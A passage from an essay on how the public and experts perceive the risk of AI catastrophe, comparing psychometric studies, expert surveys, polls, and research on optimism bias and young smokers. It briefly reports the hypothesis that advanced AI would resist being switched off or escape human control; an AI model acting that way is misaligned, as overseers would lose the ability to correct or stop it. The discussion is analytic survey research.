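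The study is more useful as a test of the method. Hussain and colleagues used the nine scales to predict the average risk ratings of hazards they had left out of the calculation, then made the same predictions from language alone. The kind of language model they used turns each word into a list of numbers, with similar lists for words that people use in similar ways. A regression can then show which numbers go with high risk ratings. The researchers built another model from free associations, the words that come to mind when people read a cue word.

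| What the prediction used | Share of the differences in average perceived risk it explained |
|---|---|
| Nine psychometric scales | 81.8% |
| Free associations | 74.9% |
| Best single text model | 71.9% |
| That text model and free associations | 79.4% |
| Nine scales and free associations | 91.0% |

On a list more than 30 times as long as the original, the old scales still did better than any other single source, but free associations captured something the scales missed. Hussain and colleagues traced much of it to the emotions a word carries and to how common and familiar the word is.

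Two factors again explained almost 80 percent of the variation in the nine scales, but this time the first explained nearly all of that, and the second explained only slightly more than the third, fourth or fifth. The first resembled dread risk and correlated at 0.82 with perceived risk. The second did not cleanly measure unknown risk, because ratings of how new and how well known a hazard is were at least as closely related to the first. With a list this varied, describing AI or any other technology as "high on dread, high on unknown" may therefore be too simple.

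### Seventy-one things AI might do

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, asked 1,100 people to rate short statements about AI in the next ten years, such as "AI improves our health" and "AI destroys humanity". The participants resembled the German population in age, gender and education. Each rated 15 of the 71 statements, chosen at random, so about 230 people rated each one. For each statement, they said whether the outcome would happen, how risky it was for them personally, how useful it was, and whether it was positive or negative overall. The researchers converted the six-point answers to a scale from −100 to 100.

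Across all the statements, perceived risk averaged 35, perceived benefit −5 and overall value −20. Participants saw the most risk in criminals misusing AI (68), AI supervising private life (67) and AI determining warfare (66).

The destruction of humanity scored only 42 for risk, ranking 28th of the 71. Participants considered it about as risky as AI deciding who gets an important loan, and less risky than AI writing the news. I doubt this rating shows that the German public doesn't take extinction seriously.

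Some participants may have given the end of humanity a lower risk rating because they didn't expect it to happen. That can't be the whole explanation, because they thought it even less likely that AI would administer justice, yet rated the risk of that at 65. Across the 71 statements, the correlation between expected likelihood and perceived risk was only 0.15, which was not statistically significant. This fits the view that risk ratings are not estimates of probability. It would also fit if people were judging how bad each development would be once it had happened, but then the end of humanity should have received the highest risk rating.

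Other answers suggest that people didn't think about the statement for long. They gave the destruction of humanity a benefit of −29 and AI art that sells for money a benefit of −38, which, taken literally, means they considered the art less useful. The typical participant finished the whole survey in under ten minutes, and Brauner and his colleagues accept that their method captures quick reactions rather than careful assessments.

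### What the weights mean

Brauner and colleagues also calculated how much perceived risk and benefit each affect whether people see a development as good or bad. Their best-known result is a pair of coefficients, +0.710 for benefit and −0.504 for risk. A development rated 10 points higher on benefit should score about 7 points higher on overall value if perceived risk is the same, and one rated 10 points higher on risk should score about 5 points lower if perceived benefit is the same.

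For "AI destroys humanity", with a benefit of −29.4 and a risk of 42.3, this gives

0.710 × (−29.4) − 0.504 × 42.3 ≈ −42,

leaving out a constant close to zero. The actual rating was −43. Together, risk and benefit accounted for 96 percent of the differences in average value among the statements.

These coefficients describe which statements people liked. Nobody in the survey had to choose between a benefit and a risk, so the results don't show that the public would accept a large danger in return for large benefits. Benefit may also have the larger weight because asking whether something is useful is nearly the same as asking whether it is positive. Average answers to these two questions had a correlation of 0.90. The 96 percent also has the weakness that Sjöberg found in the older studies, since it describes averages and not individuals.

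Perceived risk also tended to fall as perceived benefit rose, with a correlation of −0.52 across the statements. Gabbiadini et al. (2024) found a similar negative relationship between the social risk and social value people see in AI. But a technology can be both very useful and very dangerous. A system that could design new medicines, for example, might also be able to design new pathogens. If people who consider AI useful play down its dangers to be consistent, their low risk ratings are weak evidence of what they know about those dangers.

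### Experts and the public

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, put the same statements to 119 academics who work on AI, most of them in Germany. On average the academics saw less risk than the public (19 against 35) and more benefit (15 against −5), but the results differed greatly between statements.

| In ten years, AI … | Will happen: public | Will happen: experts | Risk: public | Risk: experts | Value: public | Value: experts |
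|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| destroys humanity | −20 | −76 | 42 | 31 | −43 | −81 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | 18 | −24 | 57 | 44 | −46 | −51 |
| divides society | 42 | 44 | 47 | 58 | −40 | −78 |
| independently drives automobiles | 69 | 60 | 36 | −11 | 4 | 50 |

The experts were much more confident than the public that AI would not destroy humanity within ten years, and they also rated that outcome far more negatively, at −81 compared with the public's −43. Brauner and colleagues write that the public felt more negative about it, but the ratings they list show the opposite. They told participants to assume that the development had come true when rating its value. The experts' rating is close to the bottom of the scale, where one would expect the end of humanity to be. The public rated it less negatively than criminals misusing AI, which they rated at −66.

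The public's answer could be another case of people failing to respond to the scale of a loss, or of the flippancy Yudkowsky described. Some people may also have thought the statement was silly and clicked near the middle. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations. Only about 25 academics rated each statement, too few for an exact comparison. The researchers recruited the academics through professional contacts and published email addresses, and fewer than a third of the roughly 450 invited started the survey.

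The answers about likelihood are not probabilities either. If we treated −100 as impossible and 100 as certain, the public's answers would imply a 40 percent chance that AI destroys humanity within ten years, and the experts' answers a 12 percent chance. AI experts in the forecasting tournament put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 3 percent. People evidently use a six-point scale from "will not happen" to "will happen" more loosely than they would use probabilities. The scale can still show which outcomes they consider more likely than others. The public thought it more likely than not that AI would escape human control in the next ten years, but not that it would destroy humanity. Permanent loss of control also counts as an AI catastrophe, although the statement wasn't limited to permanent loss.

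Brauner and his colleagues also calculated the weights of risk and benefit by comparing people instead of statements. Among the public, someone who saw 10 points more risk in AI than another person, but the same benefit, valued AI about 3.6 points less. Among the experts, the difference was about 2 points. The researchers suggest that familiarity with AI may lead people to give risk less weight. Neither figure is about catastrophe, since each person's scores were averages over 15 statements that might have included AI telling jokes or teaching students.

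### Germany and China

In *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024), 60 people from China and 52 from Germany rated the 71 statements. The participants from China saw less risk than those from Germany (4 against 18) and more benefit (22 against 7), and they valued AI much more highly (20 against −12).

The weights were −0.463 for risk and +0.484 for benefit in China, and −0.337 and +0.715 in Germany. The Chinese participants saw less risk in AI than the German participants did, but the risk they saw counted for more in their overall judgment. A single figure for "concern about AI" combines how much danger people perceive with how much that danger matters to them, which are separate questions.

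Most of the gap in value would remain if both groups considered a statement neutral on risk and benefit. The constant in each calculation is the value people would give such a statement, and it was about +10 for the Chinese participants and −10 for the Germans. That difference accounts for roughly 20 of the 32 points between them. Brauner and colleagues suggest trust in government as a possible reason, though they didn't measure it.

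I wouldn't conclude much about the two countries from this. The researchers found their participants through friends and colleagues, and half the Germans were 25 or younger. The German participants' average risk rating was 16 points lower than that of the 1,100 Germans in the larger survey, so the two German samples differed slightly more than the German and Chinese samples did. Only about a dozen people in each group rated each statement. The Germans rated the risk of AI escaping human control at 70 and the Chinese rated it at 7, but with so few ratings that gap could be largely due to chance.

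### Dread and unknown risk among digital hazards

Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues (2025) stayed closer to the original method in *Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence*. They asked 300 Italian workers to rate seven digital hazards on dread and unknown risk, then sorted the workers into four groups by their patterns of answers. The groups also differed in expertise and in optimistic bias, the tendency to think oneself safer than others. All four considered AI the least familiar and most uncertain of the seven hazards.

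This puts AI high on unknown risk, at least compared with other digital hazards. That doesn't mean the workers considered AI the most dangerous of them, because unknown risk was only weakly related to perceived risk in the older studies. It was more closely related to whether people saw a small accident as a warning, so a minor AI incident could alarm people more than its damage would justify. The study covered only seven digital hazards, so it can't show whether AI is more or less mysterious to people than nuclear waste or a new virus.

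Averages can also hide differences in how much people worry about hazards in general. Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026), in *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, sorted 5,255 American adults into four groups by their answers to nine questions about AI from a Pew Research Center survey. The most worried group, which they called "Extreme Alarm", contained 29 percent of the sample. The more worried a group was about AI, the more serious it considered local driving hazards such as speeding and drunk driving.

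Rafe and colleagues interpret this as support for Douglas and Wildavsky's view that people's fears reflect their outlook on the world. A simpler possibility is that some people give high ratings to any hazard a questionnaire mentions. Either way, a high rating of AI doesn't show that someone ranks it above other dangers. Researchers have to compare it with the same person's ratings of the other hazards.

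### What people have in mind when they rate AI

An average rating of "artificial intelligence" may not match any participant's view. Suppose 80 percent of participants think of a chatbot and rate AI 2 on the scale from killing people one at a time to killing many at once, while 20 percent think of a system that escapes human control and rate it 7. The average is 3, which would place AI near the bicycle in the 2013 ratings. If a film then led another 20 percent of participants to think of the second kind of system, the average would rise to 4, even though nobody had changed their mind about either kind.

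The wording of a question can also make it unclear which harm people are rating. WeLiveSecurity (2017), a security company's blog, described a survey that listed AI among 15 hazards, including nuclear power and car accidents, and asked how much risk each posed "to human health, safety, or prosperity". A respondent could have answered "very high risk" because she expected AI to take her job or because she expected it to kill her.

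An early scale for measuring fear of AI had the same problem. Liang and Lee built it from four items in a survey of Americans' fears: robots that make their own decisions, robots replacing workers, "artificial intelligence", and people trusting AI to do work. They concluded that about a quarter of Americans had a heightened fear of robots and AI. In *The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)*, Kieslich, Lünich and Marcinkowski (2020) objected that these items mix general fear with fear about jobs, and robots with software. They cited a British survey in which a quarter of people treated AI and robots as the same thing.

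Their own scale separates four things an AI system can do: recognise patterns, predict, recommend and decide. They tested it on 891 Germans, who were asked about AI that assesses loans, job applicants or patients. Respondents felt little threat from a system that recognises a disease or recommends a treatment, and more from one that decides on the treatment by itself. They found AI in medicine less threatening overall than AI in lending or hiring. So people distinguish between uses of AI when researchers ask about them separately, and the system's autonomy matters to them. But the scale covers no outcome worse than a bad decision about one person.

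More recent studies are also specific, and mostly cover everyday harms. *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education* (2026) describes a survey that asked people how concerned they were about 12 named risks of AI, then presented ten uses of AI, such as public surveillance, without naming their risks. This can show whether people who say they worry about a risk also recognise it in practice. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) criticises much of the research on perceived AI risk for assuming that the tools work. This matters for catastrophe because losing control of an AI system is a failure, even if the system is very good at everything else.

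The same problem affects comparisons between age groups. In the large German survey, older participants tended to see more risk in AI (the correlation between age and average rating was 0.20). Each person's average covers only the 15 of 71 statements they saw, so the correlation doesn't show that younger Germans worry less about an AI catastrophe.

No one appears to have published a study in which people rate an AI catastrophe itself on the full set of psychometric scales. Brauner and colleagues came closest, with the items "destroys humanity" and "can no longer be controlled by humans", but they didn't ask about dread, voluntariness, or how well anyone understands the danger. Hussain and colleagues did ask about these, but only for single words and two-word phrases.

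The standard scales for how fatal a hazard is and how many people it kills at once would reveal little about how people see extinction, because anyone who understood the question would have to give it the highest rating on both. The scales for control, knowledge and dread would be more informative, particularly if the same people also rated nuclear war and an engineered pandemic. Those could kill a similar number of people, so a large difference in perceived risk would have to come from something other than the number of deaths.

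## How public estimates compare with those of experts

The simplest way to find out whether people underestimate the probability of an AI catastrophe is to ask them and experts the same questions. Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues did this in October 2023 with 396 registered American voters and 118 AI experts, and reported the results in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024). The experts had published papers at one of the three leading machine-learning conferences in the previous three years.

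Everyone read 18 scenarios in random order, including a loss of privacy, a financial meltdown and a terrorist attack with a biological or chemical weapon. They used one slider to rate how likely advanced AI was to cause each scenario "in the next decade or two", from 0 to 100 percent, and another to rate how badly it would affect society. The researchers classed three scenarios as existential: AI takes over from governments and rules in a way most people find unacceptable, AI causes civilisation to collapse, and AI leads to human extinction.

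The voters gave higher probabilities than the experts, especially for the existential scenarios. The regression coefficient for this gap was 0.306 across all scenarios and 0.656 for the existential ones. In the kind of regression the researchers describe, a coefficient is normally a difference in log-odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it won't happen, so 0.656 means that the voters' odds were about 1.9 times the experts' (e^0.656 ≈ 1.93). For example, if the experts had put an existential scenario at 10 percent on average, the voters would have put it at about 18 percent. Given the standard error, the ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.4 to 2.7.

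The voters also expected more damage from the scenarios than the experts did, but they didn't simply give everything a high rating. Like the experts, they considered the existential scenarios much less likely than the economic and ethical ones, but much worse if they happened. The German public had likewise considered the destruction of humanity less unlikely than academics did.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues wrote that they couldn't tell which group was mistaken. Vivid subjects such as terrorism might have alarmed the voters, while the experts might have played down dangers that their own work creates. The experts who replied may also not have been typical, since only 120 of the 8,000 emailed agreed to take part, despite an offer of $50 for ten minutes' work. If worried experts were more likely to reply, the typical expert was less worried than this sample, and the real gap between voters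 and experts was wider.

### Five percent or sixteen percent

The best-known benchmark is a larger survey that AI Impacts, a research group, conducted the same autumn with 2,778 people who had published papers at leading AI conferences. AI Impacts asked some of them for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent.

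The median is the middle answer when the answers are put in order, and the mean is their total divided by the number of answers. Ten hypothetical researchers would produce the same median and mean if they answered 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 5, 15, 20, 41 and 70 percent. The two highest answers make up more than two-thirds of the total. If the highest answer were 20 percent instead of 70, the mean would fall from 16.2 to 11.2 percent and the median would stay at 5.

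The median shows what a typical researcher thinks, and a few extreme answers can't move it. The mean suits someone who has no idea which researcher is right and so gives each an equal chance. She can't ignore the one who said 70 percent, because he has a 1 in 10 chance of being right. A member of the public who says 15 percent overestimates the risk threefold if judged by the median, but is almost exactly right if judged by the mean.

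The researchers' answers also depended on which question they were asked. AI Impacts asked another group for the probability that humans' inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome. Their median was 10 percent, double the median for the broader question, even though losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction and so can't be more likely than all of them together. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the discrepancy suggests that the researchers' median isn't a very reliable benchmark.

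The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) has more recent figures. In May and June 2026 the institute asked a panel of experts about an AI catastrophe in which more than a tenth of the people alive at the start of a five-year period would be dead by its end. They answered for two possible futures. In the slow one, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical work. These are the median probabilities:

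| Catastrophe happens by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

To turn these into a single benchmark, we also need to know how likely each future is. An expert who thought they were equally likely, and ruled out anything in between, would average the last row to 6 percent. (The experts in MIT's study put each of 24 AI risks above 5 percent, according to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, but their threshold for a catastrophe was far lower than a tenth of humanity.)

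The institute's panel also provided a benchmark for ranking AI against other dangers. The median expert attributes about two-thirds of the risk of a catastrophe this large to AI if progress is rapid, and about 30 percent if it is slow.

### A smaller disaster

The institute reported both public and expert estimates for a much smaller disaster. It asked for the probability that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert said 62 percent, the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent forecasting record) said 70 percent, and the public said 35 percent.

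The public underestimated this risk by either group's standard, although an accident that kills 50 people is not an AI catastrophe. People may have pictured something more dramatic, such as a robot uprising, and not thought of the causes that experts most often expected, which were errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure and cyberattacks.

The experts also gave a 50 percent chance that the event, if it happened at all, would happen by 2035. This implies a 31 percent chance (half of 62 percent) that it would happen by 2035, about the same as the chance the public gave of it happening by 2050.

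### How much AI experts know about catastrophe

These benchmarks are useful only if people who know about AI also know about AI catastrophes. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) tested this by asking 111 people, mostly academic researchers in machine learning, how well they knew several ideas. One was instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different goals will pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as avoiding being switched off. This prediction is one of the main reasons people give for expecting AI systems to resist human control.

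Field writes in his summary that only 21 percent had heard of it, but in his detailed results 63 percent said they had never heard of it or knew only the name, so 37 percent knew at least a little. On either figure, most of them could not have considered the argument under that name. A third knew at most the name of the alignment problem, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.

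The participants who worried least also knew these ideas least well. Field concludes that better explanations would help, but people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it, so a lack of knowledge may not be why the others worried less. Some participants also agreed with an idea without knowing its name. Fifty-one percent agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, but only 37 percent knew anything about instrumental convergence, the term for this idea.

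Researchers at University College London asked over 4,000 AI researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Karanam describes how the team sorted 3,718 answers in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* Malicious use was the most common worry, at 10.6 percent, followed by misuse, misinformation and the impact on jobs. Only 3.4 percent named existential risk, though another 4 percent named alignment and control.

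Karanam takes this as a corrective to headlines about extinction. It does show that few AI researchers spend their time worrying about extinction, but not that they consider it improbable. A researcher who gives extinction a 5 percent chance may worry more about misinformation, which she sees every day, and "malicious use" could include designing a pathogen. But if so few researchers think much about extinction, many of the percentages they give in surveys are probably quick answers to an unfamiliar question, much like the public's.

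The experts who have thought hardest about the risk disagree about how large it is. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with 22 participants who disagreed about the danger. The concerned group, all experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20 percent, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 percent. When the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 researchers and experts for the chance of extinction or a comparable permanent loss of control before 2050, three mathematics professors in Gothenburg said 60 to 80 percent. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, others thought the risk was low, and some said that nobody knows enough to estimate it.

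Experts disagree this widely on other questions about AI too. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), which describes the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of 339 experts, attributes about half of the variation in their forecasts to differences between experts and the rest to each expert's own uncertainty. The median therefore also depends on which experts are invited. In the earlier forecasting tournament that Hilliard and her colleagues cited, 42 percent of the experts had attended meetups of effective altruism, a movement that takes extinction risks very seriously, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters.

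### Seven answers from the American public

Most pollsters offer people answers in words instead of percentages. The American results in the table come from Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day*, The Express Tribune and Quinnipiac University.

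| Pollster and date | What people judged | Answers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Argument, May–June 2026 | humanity going extinct because of AI | likely | 27% |
| ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos, October 2026 | human extinction due to the growth of AI | "high risk" | 33% |
| Politico and Public First, September 2026 | advanced AI destroying humanity | "significant" or "almost certain" | 37% |
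| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | future AI systems that "could potentially threaten human survival" | very concerned | 38% |
| Yahoo and YouGov, October 2025 | "AI will destroy humanity" | somewhat or very likely | 53% |
| Politico and Public First, September 2026 | advanced AI destroying humanity | at least "moderate" | 63% |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | future AI systems that "could potentially threaten human survival" | very or somewhat concerned | 73% |

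Most of the spread comes from which answers are counted. The first four rows count only firm answers and range from 27 to 38 percent, while the last three also count a milder answer and range from 53 to 73 percent. A newspaper could therefore report the same Politico poll as showing either that most Americans see a risk to humanity or that most don't see a significant one.

The statements also differ in strength. Even a person who puts the chance at 1 in 1,000 can agree that AI could potentially threaten human survival and be somewhat concerned about it. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reported lower levels of concern about "AI causing the end of humanity", at 61 percent of liberals and 44 percent of conservatives. Some of Quinnipiac's respondents may also have been thinking mainly of people misusing AI rather than of runaway AI. When asked which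 worried them more, 52 percent chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose AI agents acting on their own.

Some respondents to the September polls may also have been repeating what they had just heard. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reported that 69 percent of Americans had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. That month Evan Hubinger, a scientist at the AI company Anthropic, had put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade at more than 10 percent.

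More recently, in November 2026, pollsters asked 1,800 adults in Russia whether fears that AI could escape human control were justified or exaggerated. Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026) reported that 18 percent called them definitely justified and 41 percent rather justified, while 31 percent called them exaggerated. This majority implies little about how likely people think a loss of control is. Someone who thinks the chance is 2 percent could reasonably call the fears justified because the stakes are so high, while someone who thinks it is 20 percent could call them exaggerated if everyone around her talks as though doom were certain.

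### Turning words into percentages

"Moderate risk" has the same problem. One person may call a 1 percent chance of extinction a significant risk and another may call it small. Politico's options also mixed probability with risk, since "almost certain" describes a probability but "significant" and "moderate" can describe the risk as a whole. "Concerned" is even further from a probability because it describes a feeling about the danger.

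Suppose we try to convert the Politico answers anyway. The table gives two guesses at what people meant, and both are defensible.

| Answer | Share of people | First guess | Second guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Almost certain" | 17% | 95% | 90% |
| "Significant" | 20% | 40% | 10% |
| "Moderate" | 26% | 15% | 2% |
| Everyone else | 37% | 1% | 0.1% |
| **Median** | | 15% | 2% |
| **Mean** | | 28% | 18% |

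If the first guess is right, the median American thinks the end of humanity is three times as likely as the median researcher in the AI Impacts survey did, but if the second is right, less than half as likely. The poll doesn't show which guess is closer to the truth, so it can't show whether the typical American underestimates the probability compared with the median researcher.

AI researchers' answers are much closer to the public's when they are given in words rather than numbers. In October 2026 the website Cybernews asked 103 researchers how plausible it was that AI capable of improving itself would be a major risk to humanity within five years. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 30.4 percent said very plausible and 33.3 percent said somewhat plausible. The total of about 64 percent is almost the same as Politico's 63 percent for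 the public. The questions differed too much to show that the groups agree, but a reader could not tell from these figures that researchers' median estimate of the probability of extinction or disempowerment had been 5 percent.

The answers a survey offers can change what people report, even about their own behaviour. In 1985 Norbert Schwarz and colleagues asked Germans how much television they watched each day. When "more than two and a half hours" was the top answer on the list, 16 percent chose it. When the list started at "up to two and a half hours" and went much higher, 38 percent chose an answer above that. People seem to have taken the middle of the list as normal and placed themselves near it. They know far less about the risk of human extinction than about how much television they watch, so the answers offered in a poll probably influence their estimates of that risk at least as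 much.

Asking for a percentage avoids this vagueness but brings other problems. Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin found that some people say 50 percent when they mean that they have no idea. If 80 people out of 100 think the chance is 5 percent and the other 20 say 50 because they don't know, the median is still 5 percent but the mean is 14. Such answers could explain part of the gap between voters and experts in the study by Gruetzemacher and colleagues. In the example above, the experts' average was 10 percent. If only about a fifth of the voters said 50 percent and the rest agreed with the experts, the voters' average would rise to 18.

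Their slider may have distorted the answers in the other direction, because it started at zero and people may not have moved it far enough. It also moved in steps of 1 percent, so anyone who thought the chance of extinction was 1 in 1,000 had to choose between zero and ten times her estimate.

The organisers of the forecasting tournament found a much larger effect. The public's median estimate of the risk of extinction was 5 percent with one wording of the question and 1 in 15 million with another. A likely reason is anchoring, in which people's answers shift towards a number they have just seen. Few people have a settled estimate of the chance of extinction, so they may start from a number in the question. Taken literally, the first estimate would mean that the public is about as worried as many AI researchers, and the second that it is far less worried than even the superforecasters.

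### Too high, too low or impossible to say

For existential risks, the best comparison is still the one in which both groups answered the same questions in the same way. Compared with those machine-learning researchers, American voters in 2023 overestimated the probability. The wording can't easily explain the whole difference, since the researchers used the same slider and could also have chosen 50 percent. But if Hubinger's 10 percent is right, most of the researchers' estimates were too low and the voters' were closer.

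The public gave a lower probability than the institute's 2026 panel did for a disaster that kills 50 people or costs $100 billion. The institute's report has no public estimate for the loss of a tenth of humanity, so comparison with the panel can't show whether people overestimate or underestimate the probability of an AI catastrophe.

The two results would be consistent if the size of the disaster affected the public's estimates less than the experts'. Lichtenstein, Slovic and their colleagues found a similar pattern in people's estimates of deaths from rare and common causes. The superforecasters' estimates changed the most with size. They gave the smaller disaster a 70 percent chance and, in the earlier tournament, gave extinction through AI a 0.38 percent chance. But the comparisons with the public used different experts and were made nearly three years apart, while AI progressed rapidly,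 so the size of the disaster may not be the reason for the reversal.

The choice of benchmark matters less when judging people with extreme views. Mara's estimate of 30 percent is well above the median expert estimates of catastrophe in these surveys, though the three professors in Gothenburg would consider it too low. Someone who is sure that AI could never kill anyone has an estimate below all of these medians.

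## Whether those most exposed to a hazard make less of it

Many people believe that those who live with a danger stop noticing it. If so, people who use AI every day and the engineers who build it might worry too little about a catastrophe. The founding studies of the psychometric paradigm can't show whether this is true, because they averaged ratings across people to compare hazards. Suppose 10 climbers and 90 other people give mountain climbing an average risk rating of 4.7. That average could come from the climbers rating it 2 and the others 5, or from the climbers rating it 5.6 and the others 4.6.

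One of the nine original scales concerns the people exposed to a hazard, but participants use it only to rate how precisely those people know the risk. When the participants in 2013 gave nuclear power 3.6 on this scale, they were guessing what plant workers and neighbours know. Researchers who want to find out whether exposed people make less of a hazard have to ask those people, then compare their answers with other people's or with the risk they run.

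### Safer than average

In the late 1970s the psychologist Neil Weinstein asked 258 college students how their chances of experiencing 42 events compared with their classmates'. He reported in *Unrealistic optimism about future life events* (1980) that they generally thought good events, such as owning a home, were more likely to happen to them than to their classmates, and bad events, such as lung cancer, less likely. Any one student could have been right, but the students as a group could not, because their risks can't average out to less than the class average. Psychologists call this optimistic bias.

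Students aren't the only people who are unrealistically optimistic about their own risks. *Unrealistic Optimism About Susceptibility to Health Problems* (Weinstein, 1987) is based on a postal questionnaire about 32 hazards, answered by 296 randomly chosen residents of central New Jersey. The bias wasn't limited to any one age, sex, education level or occupation. It often arose because people judged their future risk by their past, so those who had never had a health problem expected to keep avoiding it.

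Some of this apparent optimism may come from how researchers measure it. Harris, de Molière and colleagues (2017), in *Unrealistic comparative optimism*, pointed out that participants usually compare their risk with the average person's on a scale from −3 to +3. Suppose 6 percent of people will get lung cancer, and everyone knows whether they will be among them. The 6 percent circle +3 and the other 94 percent circle −1. The average answer is −0.76, which a researcher would interpret as optimism although nobody is wrong. For the average to be zero, the future patients would have to circle almost +16, but the scale stops at +3.

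People who use evidence correctly can also look optimistic if they think a rare event is more common than it is. Suppose a disease will affect 5 percent of people, but everyone believes the figure is 20 percent. Everyone takes a test that is positive for 80 percent of those who will get the disease and 20 percent of those who won't. The 77 percent who test negative should lower their estimate of their own risk from 20 to about 6 percent, and the 23 percent who test positive should raise it to 50. On average, they put their own risk at 16 percent, which is less than the 20 percent they give the average person but more than three times the true risk. Outside this example, people get similar evidence from knowing whether they smoke and which diseases run in their family.

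Harris and colleagues ran five studies that controlled for these effects and found no remaining optimism. *Egocentrism and Focalism in Unrealistic Optimism (and Pessimism)* had already reported that people are optimistic about rare misfortunes but pessimistic about common ones, which would be odd if they simply wanted to feel safe.

Researchers can avoid much of this problem by checking each person's belief against their own risk factors. Waters, Klein and colleagues did this for breast cancer in *Correlates of unrealistic risk beliefs in a nationally representative sample*, using data from 14,426 American women. They classed 43.8 percent as too optimistic, 12.3 percent as too pessimistic and 34.5 percent as accurate. So excessive optimism seems to be real for at least one disease, even if the older method exaggerated how common such optimism is.

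People can also have an optimistic bias and still overestimate their own risk. Nautilus' *Why Everyone Thinks They're Safer Than Average* describes a survey in which people considered themselves safer from tornadoes than others, but still put their own chance of being affected at a little over 1 in 10, more than ten times too high.

### Do young smokers know the risk?

Smoking is the best-studied case of young people exposing themselves to a serious danger. For *Do Smokers Underestimate Risks?* (1990), the economist Kip Viscusi used a national survey that asked 3,119 people how many out of 100 smokers would get lung cancer because they smoked. Both smokers and nonsmokers greatly overestimated the number. According to Reason's *Up in Smoke* (1993), a report on Viscusi's later book, people aged 16 to 21 overestimated it even more than older people did. Viscusi calculated that if smokers had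 believed the scientists' figure, the smoking rate would have been 6.5 to 7.5 percentage points higher.

Other surveys have found similar overestimates. *Perceptions of health risks of cigarette smoking* (Krosnick, Malhotra and colleagues, 2017) cites one in which 14- and 15-year-olds thought, on average, that 61 out of 100 smokers would get lung cancer. People who smoke a pack a day from age 20 and stop at 40 have about a 3 percent risk of dying of lung cancer. Lifelong smokers face a much higher risk, but it is still far below 61 percent.

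Viscusi concluded that young people start smoking with ample knowledge of the danger, a conclusion that suited cigarette companies facing lawsuits from sick smokers. In *Do Adolescent Smokers Know the Risks?*, Slovic (1998) objected that a person can know how many smokers get cancer without knowing her own risk. She may not know what lung cancer is like, or she may think that the figure applies to other smokers, that her next cigarette will do no harm, or that she will stop in time.

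Slovic asked high-school students in a small coastal town in Oregon about the harm from smoking. Almost all of them, smokers included, agreed that a pack a day would eventually harm a person's health. But among the 50 who smoked at least six cigarettes a day, about a third said there was "really no risk at all" for the first few years, and about 40 percent thought the very next cigarette would probably do no harm. Nonsmokers were much less likely to agree with either statement. In a national survey from 1989, 21 percent of teenage smokers thought smoking was safe if it lasted only a year or two, compared with 3 percent of those who had never smoked.

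These beliefs matter because young smokers are poor judges of when they will quit. Among high-school seniors who smoked at least a pack a day, 32 percent said they probably or definitely wouldn't be smoking in five years. Five or six years later, only 13 percent of all these pack-a-day smokers had quit, and 72 percent still smoked at least a pack a day.

Viscusi replied in *New Cigarette Paternalism* (Regulation, 2002) that people also overestimate the severity of the harm. Scientists estimated that smoking shortened life by six to eight years, but men put the loss at 10.1 years and women at 14.8. This answers part of Slovic's objection about severity, but not the part about what dying of lung cancer is like.

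The evidence on whether smokers consider themselves safer than other smokers is mixed. In *Smokers’ unrealistic optimism about their risk*, Weinstein, Marcus and Moser asked some smokers about their own risk and others about the average smoker's. Those asked about themselves gave a lower risk of lung cancer than those asked about the average smoker, and their estimates barely rose with the number of cigarettes they smoked. The article also compares age groups in two earlier surveys. In one, smokers aged 15 to 19 rated their own risk well below the average smoker's (−0.66 on a scale from −2 to +2), while older smokers showed no such bias. In the other, neither age group did.

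Krosnick and colleagues suggest that Viscusi measured a belief that has little effect on whether people smoke, namely how likely smokers are to get lung cancer. Someone might estimate that 400 out of 1,000 smokers will get lung cancer, and 200 out of 1,000 people who never smoked. Both numbers are far too high, yet this person thinks smoking only doubles the risk, when it actually multiplies it many times. In three national surveys, most people underestimated the ratio between the two risks. Those who gave a higher ratio were less likely to have started smoking and more likely to have quit, whereas people's estimates of smokers' risk alone did not predict either.

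Young smokers can therefore overestimate how many smokers get cancer and still underestimate the danger to themselves, especially if they wrongly expect to quit. People could make a similar mistake about AI by giving a high figure for the danger of an uncontrolled system but assuming that companies will always be able to stop in time.

### Neighbours and workers

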